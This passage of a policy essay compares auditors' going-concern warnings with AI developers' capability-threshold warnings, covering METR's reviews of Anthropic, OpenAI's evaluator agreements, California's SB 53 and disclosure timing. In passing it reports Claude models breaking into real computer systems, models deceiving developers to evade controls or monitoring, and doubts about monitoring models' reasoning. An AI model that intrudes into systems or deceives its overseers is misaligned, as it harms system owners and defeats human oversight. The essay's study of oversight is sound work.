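That may be true, but 31 companies are too few to show that the stages have the same effect. The plans themselves could also explain a fall in investment. A company qualifies for the first stage because it has a convincing plan, and such plans often involve cutting or postponing spending. Investment would then fall because management did what it had promised, even if nobody outside the company had reacted. Enomoto and Asano did not examine what the plans contained.

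The result for first-stage companies held up when the researchers reweighted the comparison companies to resemble them more closely. When they instead matched companies one to one, investment clearly fell on only one of four measures. As in the other research on going-concern opinions, companies that gave a warning may also have had problems that the published figures didn't show.

Investment fell less at companies that had cross-shareholdings with a bank (each owned shares in the other). This fits the suggestion from Indonesia that a warning matters less to a bank that already knows the borrower well.

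It is hard to say whether the reform succeeded. The study covers only the years after 2009, so it can't show whether two stages did less damage than one. It also measures investment rather than bankruptcies, and a failing company may be right to invest less. The findings cast doubt on the idea that a milder public warning is harmless.

### Do early stages become public alarms anyway?

If people react to a first-stage warning as they would to a full one, a graded system will produce more alarms instead of milder ones. The Japanese results are consistent with this, and the Astra case shows how quickly it can happen with AI. OpenAI concluded from a few days of tests that it could not rule out Critical, and announced this within a day, while it was still assessing the model.

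But neither case tested a private first stage. Japanese law requires companies to publish the first-stage warning, and OpenAI chose to publish its finding. A developer can run a confirming test without telling the public about the alert.

Some private alerts will leak, but keeping the first stage private still reduces the number of public alarms. In the example above, the screen flagged 334 models and the second test cleared 261 of them. If the alerts for one in five of the cleared models had leaked, there would have been about 125 public alarms (52 leaked alerts and 73 confirmed warnings), compared with 334 if every alert had been public.

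Regular reporting also makes an early alert less conspicuous. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that teams report at fixed intervals, such as every quarter, as well as whenever effective compute has grown by a set amount or they find a dangerous capability. Someone who learns that a team has filed a report then can't conclude that it found something alarming. Similarly, an auditor who asks every client about its cash forecasts doesn't signal doubt by asking.

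If the preliminary warning has to be public, the warner can at least publish how often a full warning follows. A lender who knows that one in seven companies with a preliminary warning later receives a full one has less reason to panic than a lender who has to guess. Loan contracts could also refer only to full warnings, so that a preliminary warning would not by itself put a company in breach.

Keeping the first stage private is a mistake if outsiders could use the time to protect themselves. For example, a company that expects better-equipped attackers can install overdue patches without waiting for a confirming test. Then *d* is negative, and the trigger for a public warning should be lower. The opposite is true for a bank that might fail, because a public warning could start a run.

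## Who should make the call, and who should be told?

AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and then decide whom to tell. Whoever judges the model needs technical skill and access to the evidence, and ideally has no stake in the answer. Deciding whom to tell first requires knowing who could use the warning to protect people and who could use it to do harm.

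### Making managers assess their own company

Until the end of 2016, US accounting rules did not require managers to judge whether their company would survive, so only auditors had a formal duty to do so. ASU 2014-15 changed this and gave managers a more definite test than auditors have. Under that test, there is substantial doubt if the company will probably be unable to pay its debts as they fall due over the next year. Because "probable" means likely in US accounting, a manager who puts the risk at 40% could honestly report no substantial doubt, while an auditor with the same evidence could warn.

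The rule is stricter about rescue plans. Managers can normally count a plan only if they approved it before issuing the accounts and it will probably work. AI developers could apply the same standard to safeguards, counting a filter only once it is running and has passed its tests.

Two assessments also let readers see when managers and auditors disagree. If managers report doubt and the auditor doesn't, the reason may be harmless, such as a debt that falls due after the shorter period the auditor considers. But the managers may also know something the auditor missed.

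Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest thing in AI to a management assessment, and they can be candid. In the August 2026 report, the company raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered some of its contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious item in the report. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the gap themselves, and they learned of it about four months after it ended.

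### Who could check the developer?

A developer can hire a reviewer, as companies hire auditors. The reviewer then risks losing the client, and the developer can look for a more agreeable reviewer.

A reviewer the developer doesn't pay has no fee to lose, but still needs the developer's permission to see anything. A government body can demand evidence and enforce its decision, but it may have political motives and may not explain itself. In June 2026, US officials made Anthropic withdraw two models. They gave several reasons but did not publish the evidence.

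If the government ran an AI project, the project would still need someone separate to judge the risks. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models. The team that estimates the risk would be separate from the teams that manage it.

The most detailed plan for outside review came in January 2026 from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, because testing one model can miss dangers that arise elsewhere. The plan has four levels of assurance:

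- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly judges a particular system. The researchers recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- **Level 2** gives the auditor more non-public information and covers the company more broadly. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

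Several of the safeguards address problems that financial auditors also have. AI auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a favorable auditor. A body modeled on the PCAOB would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The researchers also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but they don't settle on one in their summary.

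Brundage and colleagues also propose that an audit's conclusion lapse when one of its main assumptions stops being true, for example after a major change to the model. A going-concern opinion does not lapse this way, so someone reading it in November may be relying on what the auditor thought in March.

The many contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which would be natural candidates for this work. These contributors have relevant experience, but their organizations could benefit if companies had to hire auditors.

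### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In 2025, METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage by Claude models and got further evidence in writing and in conversation. Its questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about whether its training methods could make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor.

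A review that METR published in May 2026 was more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any of Anthropic's weaker models, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much, and Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone, but that later evidence, including its own tests of the model, led it to agree.

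*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the review from October 2026, concerned the risk from misaligned models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not inspect the systems or records behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

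METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

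That reasoning gets weaker with each better model, because it depends on capabilities being limited. The three reviewers also could find weak arguments in the internal report but couldn't check whether it had left anything out. A report that omitted the worst incident might have looked the same to them as a complete and honest one.

### More access, less to show for it

Anthropic changed the terms that month when it announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team has six people, with nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The report's headline says Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis.

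The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If they had, a warning was due that summer, but Anthropic did not declare its research threshold met until November.

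METR's reviewers saw much more evidence this time but could publish less of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

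So the October reviewers could publish everything they wrote but had seen little, while the November reviewers had seen a lot but had to ask readers to trust them. Redactions are not always this extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond the exceptions noted in the text.

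In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who writes about AI risk, doubts that private review can replace public evidence. She argues that talk of auditing is premature because developers don't yet make standardized claims that anyone could verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A reviewer of an AI model often has only a judgment to check, with nothing like the bank statement an accountant can use to check a cash balance. Other researchers can improve on that judgment only if they can see what it is based on.

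This is a strong argument for publishing more, but private review can still be useful. At Anthropic, the prospect of outside review by METR improved the company's own check before METR had published anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems, and found three. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

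### How independent are the reviewers?

Anthropic writes that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Critics think METR falls short of what an auditor would need. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) cites METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can end its access at any time.

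The last objection is the most serious. When Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, he cited government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR can publish a disagreement with Anthropic, as it did in November, but can't make the company act on it. To give such disagreements some effect, a developer could promise in advance to start temporary safeguards whenever its reviewer thinks a threshold may have been crossed, and to keep them until the developer and reviewer agree or a named third party decides.

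OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees say in discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

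Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but said the terms fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. He thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned it down. A reviewer that hopes to be bought by the company it reviews has more money at stake than it would from any audit fee.

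### What the law requires

California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's law more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The US federal framework is also voluntary, at least formally.

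| Rule | What leads to a report | Who receives it, and when | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53: incidents** | Certain kinds of serious harm, or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls | California's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Anonymized yearly reports, due from 2027 |
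| **SB 53: internal use** | A regular schedule | The same office, normally every three months | Nothing |
| **SB 53: new models** | Release of a new or substantially changed model | The public, by the time of release | A summary of the risk assessment |
| **RAISE Act** | Safety incidents | A New York state office, within 72 hours | Yearly reports from the office |
| **EU Code of Practice** | Release of a model, or a serious incident | The European AI Office: a model report by release, an incident report within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Summaries, where these help to reduce risk |
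| **US federal framework** | Planned release of a leading model | Federal agencies, up to 30 days before release | The government has not published the framework |

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) describes reporting in its legislative findings as a way for the government to respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". But the law's fast deadlines apply to incidents. These include the theft or alteration of a model, or loss of control over one, if someone is hurt or killed. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A developer that discovered its model could help a novice make a biological weapon would not have to report an incident. The state might learn of the finding from the next quarterly summary if the developer used the model internally, or the public might learn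 of it when the developer released the model.

Deception is the exception, because in California it can be reportable before anyone is hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring if the behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The developer judges whether the risk is materially higher.

Europe comes closer to requiring notice of a capability, because the model report covers the developer's evaluations and the AI Office receives it by the time of release. Developers must also notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes a set amount of computing power, whatever the model can do. The amount of computing power is easy to check but is a rough guide to danger.

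None of these rules requires the first notice to go to the people who might be attacked. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that California officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk and employees' reports from the state's public-records law, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. If an AI model could break into a hospital's software, the hospital would have to rely on the developer or an official to tell it.

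### The case for telling a regulator first

A confidential notice gives people time to prepare. Software makers can repair a flaw before attackers know about it, and officials can check an alarming result before it moves share prices or leads another government to speed up its own program. A developer may also be franker in private and describe exactly how a model helped with a weapon, which it should never do in public.

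A warning gets much harder to keep secret as more organizations receive it. Suppose each organization has a 1% chance of leaking it in any month. One regulator would have a 97% chance of keeping the secret for three months. With 50 organizations, the chance that none of them leaks falls to 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%. A developer that wants to warn many defenders should therefore expect the public to find out soon, and have a statement ready.

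The case against confidential notice is that the warning can stay secret permanently, which prevents outsiders from objecting to a bad decision about it. A regulator that receives a warning and does nothing shares the blame if harm follows, so it has its own reason to keep the warning quiet. It may also depend on the developer for expertise or want the country's companies to stay ahead.

Bank supervisors have already faced this problem. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Depositors did not see these findings because supervisors keep them confidential. Publishing them might have started the run sooner, but confidentiality did not prevent the run, and without public pressure the bank could leave problems unfixed for longer.

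### A notice that becomes public by default

Security researchers usually report a software flaw privately to its maker, then publish it after a fixed time, often 90 days, whether or not the maker has repaired it. This is a workable compromise, because the deadline gives the maker both time to repair the flaw and a reason to do so before it becomes public.

A similar rule for capability thresholds could work as follows:

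1. Within three days of concluding that a model has crossed a threshold, or that it can't rule this out after a confirming test, the developer tells a regulator and its outside reviewer.
2. The regulator and the developer warn the defenders who can act, with only the details they need.
3. After 30 days, the developer publishes the finding and the reviewer publishes its own opinion. Both leave out instructions that would help an attacker.
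4. Only the regulator can extend the delay, once and for a fixed time. It publishes the number of extensions it has granted.

The periods are guesses, and a regulator would need to adjust them. The important feature is that publication happens unless an official stops it, so a named official must decide to keep something secret. Thirty days would not be enough to repair most open-source software, as Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview showed. But the developer could publish what the model can do while withholding individual flaws.

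To prevent anyone from rewriting the finding during the delay, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it on the first day, as Anthropic did with unrepaired flaws in April. If fingerprints appeared only after bad news, publishing one would reveal that there was bad news. Every developer could avoid this by publishing one each month, including for reports that found nothing.

Who is told first should depend on the danger. If a model is already public and people are using it in attacks, defenders need to know at once, and keeping the finding secret for 30 days mainly protects the developer. If the danger is biological weapons, health agencies and companies that make DNA to order could do a good deal with a month's notice, while most of the public could do little.

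### Staff who report, and penalties for silence

Deadlines only help if the developer admits what it found, and employees may be the only other people who know. SB 53 protects staff from retaliation if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. They can report their concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or a colleague with the power to investigate, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

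An engineer outside the safety team who notices a suspicious result may not qualify. The danger test is also hard to meet. A tester who thinks an evaluation is too weak to detect a weapons capability can't point to a specific danger, because the complaint is that nobody knows whether one exists.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a lower bar for staff of a government project, who would need only a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Staff would also have a dissent channel that must resolve their complaints, not just record them, and could use a representative to stay anonymous. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

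California's penalties for silence are small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If declaring a threshold crossed would cost a developer $50 million in delay, as in the earlier invented example, a single penalty would not change its decision even if discovery were certain, though the harm to its reputation might.

Larger penalties could backfire if they punished developers for being wrong. After Sweden began punishing missed warnings, auditors also issued warnings about more of the companies that went on to survive. A developer can also test less to avoid finding results it would have to report. The heaviest penalties should therefore apply to hiding a result or skipping a required test. A developer that tested properly but reached the wrong answer should face little or no penalty.

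SB 53 also holds a developer to the safety framework it publishes, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Nathan Calvin of Encode accused Anthropic of being the first company to write a separate, weaker compliance framework that included nothing binding on its internal use of models. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

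### The proposals before Congress

The main federal bill in late 2026 is the Frontier Act. Anthropic's leaked draft was a variation on it that Mowshowitz judged stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would not have required outside evaluators to have a license. It would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, which is very late to let anyone overrule a developer.

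The draft would also have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than passing nothing. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better.

In November, Amodei outlined a plan with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. The plan would go well beyond the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged earlier in the autumn to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Under a pledge, each company chooses its reviewers and their terms, as the differences between Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements show.

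Congress could give the final decision to a federal body and still leave the state reporting rules in place. If Congress overrides those rules without creating a federal duty to report, developers will have to tell fewer people than they do now.
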